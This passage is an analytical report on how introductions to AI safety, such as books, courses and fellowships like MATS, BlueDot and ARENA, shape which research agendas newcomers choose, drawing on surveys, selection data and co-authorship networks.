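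Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed a much narrower group in late 2020. With help from advisers, it invited 242 people it expected to do an unusual amount of good in their careers, in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity. It offered each person $200 for a questionnaire that took about three hours, and 217 replied.

Open Philanthropy asked respondents to "Tell us about how you first learned about EA/EA-adjacent ideas", a category that included Bostrom's work on existential risk. It then read the answers and sorted them by source. Another person played some part in 79 of the 217 cases, or 36%. Podcasts accounted for about 2%, compared with about 7% in that year's Effective Altruism Survey.

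Timing probably explains the difference. Half of the invited group had come across these ideas by 2015, and the 80,000 Hours podcast only started in 2017. People typically took two to four years after first hearing of the ideas to become well enough known for an adviser to recommend them. A similar survey today would still miss most of the people who started with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or BlueDot's current courses, because surveys of established people are a few years behind the introductions that newcomers are using.

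Sorting the answers also required some guesswork. Suppose a friend tells someone about *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an online novel by Yudkowsky, and that person loves it and ends up spending a lot of time on LessWrong. Open Philanthropy credited the novel in such cases, reasoning that anyone could have made the suggestion but no other book could have taken the novel's place. It counted a case as personal contact only when the friend was central to the story, which lowered the share credited to personal contact from 36% to about 26%. This rule depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and Open Philanthropy concedes in its write-up that it "may be ill-advised and inconsistent".

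The median respondent was 20 at first contact. Many students are choosing what to specialise in at about that age, which is when courses had the most influence at West Point. So introductions seem to reach future researchers at a time when they could influence what those researchers work on.

### How much credit introductions get

In the 2020 survey, respondents also named up to four factors that had most increased their expected positive impact on the world, compared with what usually happens to people of similar ability and background. They gave 867 answers, ranging from medical school to a supportive family. A little under half had a clear connection to effective altruism or neighbouring communities.

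Respondents then rated 34 organisations, written works and meeting places on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot". Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into points, with "slightly hindered" worth −1 and "helped" worth 3, so someone who chose both for the same book gave it the average, 1 point. No item received more than 10% of all the points.

In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose reports that organisations got 60% to 70% of the credit on these measures, written works 20% to 30%, and groups and forums 10% to 20%. On the one measure that also included conversations with particular people, those people got about 30% and written works about 15%. Even so, the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer each scored about as well as some organisations. Readers of Bostrom and Yudkowsky would have learned a separate definition.

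The figures for conversations matter when testing the premise that an introduction still has an effect after allowing for mentors and other influences. If respondents credit people twice as much as books, a researcher who compares readers of two books without asking whom they talked to could easily mistake a friend's influence for an author's.

There are also reasons to distrust the credit respondents gave. Open Philanthropy, which ran the survey, funded much of the field and knew who had given which answer. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own high ranking. OpenAI did well on some measures partly because its employees rated it highly. Rose also describes the data as mainly success stories. A student who read *Superintelligence*, found it absurd and went to study biased risk scores instead would probably not have been invited to respond, although the book would have influenced her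 choice of problem as much as anyone's.

Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, in which many people credited the 80,000 Hours podcast, has the same weakness. Advertising results from 80,000 Hours suggest that hundreds of thousands of people can see an introduction without many of them entering the field. Over two and a half years, the charity spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, while its newsletter list grew from about 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. An internal analysis in 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted, and it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. The charity admits that its review is more positive than a longer one would have been, which makes this unflattering result easier to believe.

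### People looking for a way in

Newcomers who are still deciding what to do are better evidence than established researchers of whether people's choices can be steered. In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, ran a survey open to anyone interested in AI safety. One of its organisers, commenting on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, estimated from the timing of the responses that half came from Robert Miles's audience.

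If the estimate is right, one YouTube presenter, Miles, had reached half of a sample that the organisers had tried to make as wide as possible. That fits the premise that people rely on a few introductions, but it could also just mean that Miles's viewers were the ones who saw the survey link. If a popular blogger had shared it instead, half of the responses might have come from the blog's readers.

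The survey asked what information people were missing and what would help them. Compared with people in industry, academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews and ideas for projects or problems. People in industry were more interested in jobs, internships, fellowships and ways to signal their ability to employers. Only 31 academics and 89 people from industry answered the question about help.

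Someone who asks for a list of research problems hasn't settled on one, and may well start with whatever is near the top of the list. Such requests are reasonable evidence that some newcomers are open to steering. The same organiser recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for a kind of help that already existed, unaware that it did. Her memory of the figure is vague, but if newcomers see only a small part of what is available, which part they see matters more.

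A later survey about AI Safety Fundamentals, the programme that became BlueDot's, drew 61 responses after it was announced on LessWrong. Asked about their plans after the course, the vast majority said they would look for a job, internship or fellowship. Many planned more reading or a doctorate or other degree, and only two said they would seek funding. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys* treats the last figure as surprising. It may also mean that mentors will choose many of these newcomers' problems, because fellows usually work on something a mentor has proposed, while researchers with their own grants can often pursue their own ideas.

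### What persuades machine-learning researchers

Researchers who build AI systems are a different audience because they already have a field and a problem to work on. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, emailed people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences to invite them to an interview about AI. The first email didn't mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid attracting mainly people who were already worried about them.

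Gates (2022) reported that about 39% of the first 86 researchers interviewed had heard of AI alignment, though not all of them could have defined it, and about 76% had heard of AI safety. Across all 97 interviews, 41% had heard of alignment. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, and the share is surely higher now. Most of these researchers first learned about alignment in a 40- to 60-minute conversation with Gates.

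Gates also gave the interviewees a particular definition of the field. When asked about the biggest risks of AI, many brought up fairness, privacy or surveillance. Gates then argued that much more capable systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", which would be dangerous, and that they would have an incentive to avoid being shut down. Gates often argued back when people disagreed, so the interviews were closer to discussions than to neutral questioning.

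Of 95 people, 55 called the first argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. Common objections were that ordinary progress in AI would solve the problem, that developers would test their systems before releasing them, and that people aren't perfectly aligned with one another either. Seventeen people thought misuse was a bigger danger.

Accepting the argument made little difference to whether people wanted to work on the problem. Among the 50 people who gave an opinion on both, about a third of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, and the share was similar among those who rejected it. The comparison is biased, because Gates tended not to ask people who rejected the arguments whether they would work on alignment, and the few who were asked may have been unusually open to it. But most people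 who found the argument valid still didn't want to work on alignment, because they had other priorities or felt they were the wrong people for the job.

In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates suggests that researchers interpreted the question they were asked as a more practical one, about whether they were free to take on an alignment project close to their existing work. The 13 who were interested but not yet involved mostly said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Gates concluded that people who want to recruit experts should offer them concrete problems related to their current work instead of general philosophical ideas.

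Marius Hobbhahn, who spoke to more than 100 academics as a doctoral student, came to a similar view. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys*, he found that explaining worked better than trying to convince, and that papers the academic community already accepted were especially useful as a starting point. If so, Christian's chapters on reinforcement learning might recruit more machine-learning researchers than Bostrom's paperclip example, though neither Gates nor Hobbhahn tested the books.

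Some interviewees also took "alignment" to mean ethics. Others said they already worked on safety, but meant present-day problems such as robustness or privacy. A researcher who says yes to "Would you work on alignment?" may therefore be agreeing to something the interviewer would not count as alignment. Surveys need to define their terms, or they will record differences in vocabulary as differences in interest.

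People who worked on present-day safety and related subjects, including fairness, privacy and interpretability, were among the most receptive. Of these 17 people, 14 accepted the first argument at some point, compared with fewer than half of the computer-vision researchers. Gates warns that the comparisons between subfields were chaotic and shouldn't be trusted. Even so, the results don't support the idea that people who study present harms are closed to arguments about future ones.

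Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had caused them to take a new action in their work. Of the studies covered here, this one comes closest to tracking what people did after an introduction to the field.

The answers are hard to interpret, partly because the questions allowed only yes or no. A "new action" could be a change of research topic or a single conversation with a colleague. The researchers were also replying to the person who had spent an hour interviewing them, which may have encouraged polite answers. There was no comparison group, and several striking new AI models came out between the interview and the email, so some researchers might have changed their minds about advanced AI that spring without being interviewed.

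Surprisingly, none of the 12 had told Gates that they were interested in alignment research. This may be chance. If everyone had the same 15% probability of reporting a new action, there would be about a one in six chance that none of the 11 interested people who replied would report one. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using stated interest at the end of a course to predict what people will work on.

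Larger surveys have a different weakness. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine-learning researchers in the summer of 2022, and those who had thought more about very advanced AI were more likely to want society to prioritise safety research. A survey taken at one time can't show whether reading about the subject worried them or they read more about it because they were already worried.

### What one graduate's account can establish

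Personal accounts can include details that surveys leave out. The graduate who credited the interpretability unit with changing his work says in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that he was a software engineer with some prior reading when he started. He liked the idea of interpretability as an attempt to "read the source code of neural networks", and he is now working on a project called Circuit Generalization. He also says that weekly discussions with about eight other participants helped him retain the material.

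This is decent evidence about the order of events. He took the course, one unit stood out, and he started a project on its subject, which others could confirm exists. He also identifies the part of the course that mattered to him, which a comparison of average results from two courses can't do. His description of how a reading could lead to a project makes the premise about problem choice more believable.

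But the same details suggest another explanation. Software engineers read source code, so a comparison with it was always likely to appeal to him. Interpretability may have been the obvious choice for someone with his skills, whichever course he took. He also wrote only a few weeks after finishing, and we don't know whether he will still be working on circuits in two years. People who found the unit dull and didn't change their plans have little reason to write a post about it.

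For cases like this, Open Philanthropy planned a good follow-up question after respondents listed their most important influences: "would another event have had a similar impact if this one didn't?" The answer would still be a guess, but a more specific question could help. If the graduate had written down before the course that he planned to build evaluations for AI models, his move to interpretability would look much more like steering. If he had already bookmarked three papers on circuits, it would look more like attraction.

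### Evidence about choosing a problem

Even the most relevant questions in these surveys stop short of the choice between research agendas.

| Survey | Closest question | What the answers leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | What most increased your expected positive impact? | Whether people changed problems or got better at the same one |
| AI Safety Support, 2021 | What information are you missing? | What people worked on once they had it |
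| AI Safety Fundamentals | What will you do after the course? | Which problem the job, fellowship or degree involved |
| Gates, 2022 | Did the interview cause you to take any new actions in your work? | What the actions were |
| Effective Altruism Survey, 2024 | Which factors were important for getting involved? | Whether people work on AI at all |

The 2022 Effective Altruism Survey allows a rough comparison between where people first heard of effective altruism and what they came to care about. Among those who first heard of it through 80,000 Hours, 9.6% gave animal welfare the highest possible priority, compared with 11.8% of all respondents. The difference is small, and people who already cared about animals may have been more likely to start elsewhere. The survey also predates the decision by 80,000 Hours to concentrate on AI. Finally, the comparison is between whole causes, and two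 people who both give AI the highest priority could still disagree completely about whether to study neural networks, theories of agency or biased risk scores.

Another survey, announced in *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, was designed to compare people's first exposure to AI safety and their initial impressions with the arguments they now found convincing. Its organisers expected about 100 responses from forums and discussion groups. In a later comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys*, an organiser mentioned a 70-person survey of "what converted you", possibly the same one, and offered to share the results privately. Such data could show whether people who started with different introductions now believe different things. To learn whether they also work on different things, the organisers would have to ask respondents what they were working on and what they had planned to work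 on before the introduction.

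## What training and career data show about the problems newcomers choose

Training programmes have better records of which problems newcomers choose than surveys do, because a fellowship has to match each newcomer with a problem. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, has the fullest records. It had worked with 446 fellows by early 2026 and now runs three rounds a year. Fellows who joined in summer 2026 got twelve weeks with a mentor, housing, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing.

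Interpretability is a good test of whether introductions affect what newcomers work on. Starter courses teach it with tools that beginners enjoy, many newcomers want to work on it, and MATS has tried to stop it from dominating the fellowship.

### How a MATS fellow gets a problem

MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust". Its staff choose advisers, the advisers rate researchers who apply to be mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their own projects. For winter 2024–25, the staff listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, and 12 joined. The advisers scored mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly reviewing people in the advisers' own research areas, and the median applicant had four reviews. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more, and it took some who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied and correct for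 possible adviser biases.

Fellows have limited freedom when choosing a project. When MATS asked about this after its winter 2023–24 round, the most common arrangement was for mentors to "shape" the project, and some mentors assigned a topic or offered a list. Someone who joins an interpretability mentor may choose which part of a network to study, but probably won't work on theories of agency.

Mentors also set their own entrance tests. That winter, Neel Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on an open problem in mechanistic interpretability, and another mentor asked for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system. Tests like these favour people who already like the mentor's agenda, but they don't always require experience in it. In a 2025 round, five of Nanda's eight fellows had done very little mechanistic interpretability before.

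Introductions matter mainly before this process starts. MATS told applicants in 2023 that its ideal candidate would know as much about the field as someone who had finished the AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course. The course could help a person get in, but the problems on offer depended on the mentors.

### How MATS cut back on interpretability

In winter 2023–24, 52% of the fellows' final presentations featured interpretability, and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability in particular. The interpretability talks filled the first day of a two-day event. BlueDot's 2023 course spent two weeks on scalable oversight and only one on interpretability, so time on a syllabus doesn't explain this popularity.

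MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and planned to support more work on evaluations, oversight and control. It had about 60 fellows in a field of perhaps 500 technical researchers, and its staff worried that a lopsided choice of mentors could unintentionally steer the whole field.

For the winter 2024–25 round, 87 people applied to be mentors. The published breakdown by track adds up to 86:

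| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Share accepted | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency, including agent foundations | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

Of the MATS tracks, interpretability had the most mentor applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. A gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if MATS had treated every track alike. But MATS had said beforehand that it wanted less interpretability, so the gap was probably deliberate. Hostility among the advisers is an unlikely explanation, because six of the twelve worked on some kind of interpretability.

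The cut was smaller for fellows than for mentors. Each accepted interpretability mentor got 2.6 fellows on average, compared with 2.2 in oversight and control, so interpretability still had 23% of the fellows. That figure is a share of fellows, grouped by their mentor's track, while the earlier 52% is a share of talks that featured the subject, so the two aren't directly comparable. Even so, interpretability's share clearly fell a lot in a year, while BlueDot's course still gave it one session. The decisions of MATS's staff and advisers explain this change much better than anything newcomers were reading.

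A shortage of mentors doesn't fully explain what newcomers work on. The 87 people who applied to mentor at MATS asked for 223 fellows in total, but the program had room for about 80. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor. MATS was short of places for fellows, and its choice of mentors determined which agendas got them.

Introductions may also have influenced the supply of mentors. If a course in 2021 persuaded someone to take up interpretability, that person could be offering to supervise others by 2025. The course would then indirectly influence newcomers who had never taken it. Nobody has published data that follow people through both steps.

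### The 2026 applicants

The most detailed figures come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses, dated 10 May 2026, of how the programme selects its fellows. The analyses are unsigned and are on a separate website from MATS's own, but they use internal application records and include recommendations for the next round, so someone at MATS or working for it almost certainly produced them. One technical note mentions saving a problem to "project memory", which suggests that an AI assistant did some of the work.

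This might explain why the written summaries sometimes contradict the tables. For example, according to the text of MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants whose highest degree was a bachelor's grew, but in the table it fell from 44% to 35%. The numbers below come from the tables.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applications for summer 2026, of which 126 led to offers. Applicants could choose more than one track:

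| Track chosen | Applicants | Applicants with an offer | Share with an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

About three-quarters of applicants chose the empirical track and almost a third chose theory. The emphasis on experiments in starter courses could explain this, but so could a pool of programmers who would have preferred experiments anyway. The 36 offers to theory applicants are even weaker evidence about theory, because they include anyone who ticked both boxes and then joined an interpretability mentor. According to the table, theory applicants advanced at a higher rate than empirical ones at only one stage, when mentors ranked the final-round candidates, although the summary puts them ahead at most stages.

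At that final stage, 804 people applied to particular mentors' projects, which MATS calls streams. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups most of the empirical streams by subject, leaving out Nanda's because he runs a separate selection process. Of these applicants, 604 applied to at least one interpretability stream, 699 to at least one on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and 627 to at least one on control and oversight. At least 499 people must therefore have applied to both interpretability and evaluations streams (604 + 699 − 804 = 499).

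So most of these applicants were willing to work on more than one agenda, which is good evidence that the mentor who picks them can change what they do. Some may have had a firm favourite and applied elsewhere only to improve their odds. But an applicant who prefers interpretability and only gets an offer from an evaluations mentor still has to choose between working on evaluations and turning down the place.

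Interpretability was also harder to get into. Its 604 applicants competed for eight streams, and 6.8% of them made a mentor's ranked list. Control and oversight had 13 streams, and 9.4% of its applicants made a list. If MATS had set the number of streams by applicants' interests alone, interpretability might have had more.

The mentors wanted different skills too. Among interpretability applicants with otherwise equal scores, those who scored one standard deviation higher in maths had about three times the odds of appearing on a list. For control and oversight, the same difference raised the odds by only about 16%, though the summary wrongly describes this effect as strongly negative. A maths graduate is therefore more likely than a software engineer to end up in interpretability, even if both have read the same books and want the same place.

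### What alumni do next

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%. The share among all the alumni surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were.

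Mechanistic interpretability was a common interest among alumni who planned to continue in research, though MATS gives no figure. A few answers describe a change of direction. One person said that without MATS they would probably have done some work on agent foundations later. Another said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and wasn't sure the change was for the better. Both came close to reporting that they were steered, but they attributed the change to a fellowship they joined after becoming interested in the field.

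A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, got 123 replies, but MATS gives no response rate. In the cohorts reported separately, 83% to 100% of respondents worked for an AI safety organisation, though according to the analysis, successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A newcomer who gets both skills and a reference from an interpretability researcher has good reasons to stay in interpretability.

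MATS advertises that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In one notice, it limits this figure to people who graduated before 2025, and it doesn't report how many of them it traced.

Christopher Clay used a different method and got a similar figure. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, he examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that around 80% were still in AI safety. He relied on AI tools and quick personal judgements, and told a reader that he had been "eyeballing it a bit". The sample also includes only people who listed a fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who left the field might be less likely to do.

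Clay found that 21.5% of these people had done at least one other fellowship. Thirteen had moved between MATS and SPAR, another mentored research programme, and seven between MATS and ARENA, a technical training course. Newcomers can change agendas each time they join another programme.

The best career data on a starter course come from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment course impact*. BlueDot offered places to 342 people and estimated from their applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. Two years later, it looked up each person online and sent out a survey, and found that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full-time. Because BlueDot looked up everyone, this result depends less on who answered the survey.

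Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. BlueDot believes that most of the other 20 wouldn't have entered the field without the course. Even if all 20 entered because of the course, they make up about 6% of the people it admitted. The course may have helped the other 85 find jobs sooner, but they already wanted to enter the field before it began.

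BlueDot reviewed the CVs and websites of the 123 people but didn't report which agendas they worked on. More recent evidence is only suggestive. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists what appear to be participants' projects on interpreting a model's hidden reasoning, testing models for sycophancy and reproducing a study of AI persuasion. These resemble the experimental work in BlueDot's courses, but BlueDot decides which projects to publish.

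### What participants like and where the jobs are

ARENA runs a five-week, full-time course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety. It received 571 applications for its summer 2026 round, up from about 370 for its January round. The course begins with an optional week of basics, followed by a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and ends with a week for projects.

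All 26 people who finished the summer course named their favourite part. Nine chose interpretability, eight reinforcement learning and one evaluations. Yet they ended the course more confident in evaluations (7.3 out of 10) than in the other two subjects. They estimated that learning the evaluations material on their own would have taken 1.3 weeks, compared with 2.4 for interpretability. Some also found the evaluations exercises less polished. Part of interpretability's appeal may therefore come from harder and better exercises, rather than a belief that it will prevent more harm.

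Eighteen of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly during the course, and four called the change significant. ARENA doesn't report what those goals were before or after. Six had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up by the end, but all had secured them before the course started. Twenty-four of the 29 people in January's group were applying for technical safety jobs or planning to.

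No one seems to have published a count of AI safety job listings by research agenda. The nearest substitute is a count of people already in post. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese listed technical safety organisations, assigned each to a category and estimated its full-time staff. The last row of this table adds up his figures for organisations that were active in 2025:

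| | Interpretability | Evaluations | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's alignment course, March 2024 | One session of seven | No session of its own | None |
| ARENA, 2026 | One taught week of four | One taught week of four | None |
| MATS fellows, winter 2024–25 | 18 of 77 (23%) | 17 (22%) | Some of the 10 in AI agency (13%) |
| Technical safety staff, 2025 | 122 of 604 (20%) | 100 (17%) | 8 (1%) |

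The courses and the jobs match fairly well for interpretability and agent foundations, but they would also match if course designers had followed the field and the courses had no influence. Evaluations are a better test because course participants liked that topic much less. All 100 evaluations staff work for three organisations that McAleese says were founded in 2023: METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. A graduate who loved the interpretability week could easily take a job at one of them. Apollo's head told MATS that Apollo wouldn't exist without its fellowship, so newcomers sometimes create the jobs that later newcomers apply for.

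The lack of employers is probably a bigger obstacle for agent foundations than the lack of a week in BlueDot's course. McAleese lists three active organisations with eight staff between them, and counts MIRI's technical research as closed since 2024. MATS took more than eight fellows into its AI agency track in one winter, though that track also covers other subjects. Someone persuaded by a book to work on agent foundations would have few places to apply, and might switch to experiments to earn a living.

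The growth of governance work had little to do with syllabuses. McAleese estimated that about 100 people worked in non-technical AI safety in 2022 and 500 in 2025. The European AI Office, which opened in 2024, accounts for 50 of them. BlueDot's March 2024 course spent only one session on technical approaches to governance, but governments can hire people for new departments regardless of what they studied.

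McAleese's counts are rough. He found organisations with an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate staff numbers. He counted all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff as interpretability researchers and none of Google DeepMind's 30, even though Nanda leads an interpretability team there. Without Anthropic, interpretability's share falls to about 15%. A researcher at CHAI said that CHAI had about 18 technical safety staff, not 10, and that the list missed Chinese groups and academics who don't describe their work as AI safety. Most people who audit software for bias would be missing for the same reason, so these data can't show whether defining alignment separately from fairness leads newcomers away from fairness work.

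### Money, tools and early results

Funding could have made interpretability popular without help from introductions. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into the field after early successes. Two of the larger interpretability employers on McAleese's list, Goodfire and Transluce, were founded in 2024 and together have 44 staff. Money also affects which mentors newcomers can work with. The number of fellows MATS can take depends on donations, and donors give partly because they like the mentors.

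But funding isn't fully separate from introductions. Donors also listen to podcasts and read books, and they may put money into an agenda because so many talented newcomers want to join it. To distinguish their effects, researchers would need to know whether interest in interpretability rose before or after the grants, but the available figures start too late for that.

Ease of entry is a stronger rival explanation. Nanda considers mechanistic interpretability unusually easy to learn alone because it has so much teaching material, and a beginner can make enough progress in about twelve hours to apply to work with him. His typical fellow publishes at least one paper at a leading machine-learning conference. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of MATS fellows said their publication record was an obstacle to a successful career in AI safety. An agenda in which people can publish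 quickly would attract newcomers even if every introduction gave it less space.

The beginner-friendly software behind BlueDot's interpretability exercises makes entry easier too, and each new group of participants gives researchers another reason to improve it.

Interpretability research itself has changed as well. Researchers have put enormous effort into sparse autoencoders, the tool whose output BlueDot's participants browsed in 2024. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that a steering vector, a simple adjustment to the network's internal activity, worked best in a project to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. Someone who chose interpretability because of the BlueDot exercise might now have a mentor who prefers other methods. A headcount would still record this person as working on interpretability, even though the mentor had changed most of their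 daily work.

Newcomers' prior ambitions also affect which problems they choose. A reader commenting on MATS's winter 2023–24 report suggested that the program had been slow to add governance mentors, and that its culture and selection process might therefore produce fellows who disproportionately wanted to join large AI companies. Those fellows would have a reason to learn whatever the companies were hiring for.

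Mentors and jobs are the best supported of these explanations for what people do once they reach a fellowship. Introductions may still influence who applies and how prepared they are.

### Following people who narrowly missed out

These programmes could learn much more from records they already have. The evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters examined 17 of them, including MATS, ARENA and BlueDot, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. BlueDot claims that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted.

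Thomas-Walters recommends a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above and just below the cut-off for admission. If a programme admits people who score at least 70, applicants who scored 69 and 71 are probably very similar, but only those who scored 71 got in. Researchers could then look up what both groups were doing eighteen months later. A single round usually has too few applicants for this, so she suggests that programmes combine their data.

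MATS looks like a suitable place to try it because its selection is imprecise. In three earlier rounds, applicants' answers on their forms explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of them. Many people just below the cutoff must therefore have been about as good as those just above it. In 2026, MATS offered places to 126 people and put another 63 on its waiting list.

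Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the program mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if many would have got there eventually. When another reader proposed choosing among the best applicants at random, Kidd objected that very capable AI may be only a few years away and that every round matters. That is a reasonable objection to random selection, but looking up applicants MATS has already rejected wouldn't slow anything down.

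The same design could test whether mentors influence what people work on. Researchers would follow applicants who narrowly got a place with an interpretability mentor and those who narrowly missed one. If those who missed out mostly ended up in interpretability anyway, prior interest would be the better explanation. If they went into a mix of evaluations, control and other work, the mentors probably influenced what the first group chose.

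To test introductions in the same way, researchers would also need to know what each applicant had studied first. MATS already has some of this information from its 2026 form, which asked about structured courses applicants had taken. However, a bug swapped the follow-up questions with those about research programmes.

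## What co-authorship and citation patterns show

Training programmes usually lose track of people within a year or two, but researchers who publish leave a much longer record of their collaborators, citations and topics. Several recent studies have used these records to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. If definitions that merge the two fields sent newcomers to different work than definitions that separate them, we would expect researchers to form separate groups. But differences in training, jobs and funding would also produce separate groups, so these studies can rule out that definitions have this effect but can't show that they do.

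### Five authors and three kinds of link

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol write about safety, and Dan and Eve write about ethics. Ann, Bob and Carol have each written a paper with each of the other two. Dan has written one with Eve and one with Carol. Four of these five links are within a group, so homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, is 80%. The baseline for comparison is 40%, the share that random pairing would give, because four of the ten possible pairs are within a group.

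Suppose Carol's paper with Dan was about ethics, which gives her a mixed record. Everyone still has the same co-authors, but homophily depends on how her links are counted. If she counts as a group of her own, only two of the five links are within a group, and homophily falls to 40%. If the calculation leaves out her links, both remaining links are within a group, and homophily rises to 100%.

Co-authorship shows who collaborates, but not what people learn from reading. Eve might build on Ann's work for years without meeting her, and only Eve's citations would show it. If Bob and Eve both studied why chatbots flatter people without knowing of each other's papers, citations wouldn't connect them either, and only a comparison of the texts would.

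A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and an evaluation metric does a very similar job afterwards. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) found that papers on the two subjects seldom cite each other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other work on reward models.

### How far apart are the authors?

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for terms such as "reward hacking" and "algorithmic bias". In a test on 225 papers with known labels, this search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but it also returned many irrelevant ones. They therefore had a language model read each remaining title and abstract and decide whether the main topic was safety, ethics or neither. This left 6,442 papers. On a sample of 120 decisions, two human annotators each agreed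 with the model more than 90% of the time.

In the resulting network of authors, homophily was 83.1%. Random pairing would give about 50% with two groups of equal size, so this is a real divide. Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that shared an author. Homophily was lower in that network, at 71.2%. One person who publishes on both subjects can link many papers.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate authors through shared co-authors. They found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five steps. When they kept every link in place but randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels, the expected figure was 21.5%. The two groups are therefore somewhat further apart than chance would predict.

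Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of a random colleague in ethics. Part of the apparent separation between the fields may arise because ethics researchers are sparsely connected to researchers in both fields. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for within-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

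Roytburg and Miller claim that contact between the safety and ethics fields depends on a few people. They traced the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors and found that 58.0% ran through the 1% of authors with the most connections. They tested this against two kinds of random network, one with shuffled labels and one that kept each author's number of co-authors but redrew who worked with whom.

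| Share of shortest paths between the fields | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Shuffling the labels lowers the figure only from 58.0% to 52.9%. The difference is statistically significant, but most of the concentration isn't specific to safety and ethics. In this network, a few very well-connected people are on the shortest path between almost any two sets of authors, even sets chosen at random.

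Roytburg and Miller write that removing the best-connected authors damages the real network far more than the random ones, but their table doesn't support this. After they removed 200 authors, the top 5%'s share of paths fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 in the random network with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with redrawn links. These figures don't show that the conversation between safety and ethics would collapse if a few people left.

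Just over half of the authors in the analysis have mixed records, so Carol's case is typical. A mixed record might mean an even balance between safety and ethics papers, or one ethics paper among twenty on safety. The 83.1% homophily figure depends heavily on how the calculation treats these people, and the field is less polarised than that figure suggests, because most established authors have written about both subjects.

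Roytburg and Miller included only authors with at least two papers in the collection, which is the biggest limitation for judging whether introductions steer newcomers. This is a standard way to study a field's core, but it removes most newcomers. Someone who took a course in 2024 and published a first paper in 2025 is not in the network. Even for people in the network, the data can't show whether they chose their collaborators because of their definition of alignment or picked up the definition from their collaborators.

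### What counted as safety

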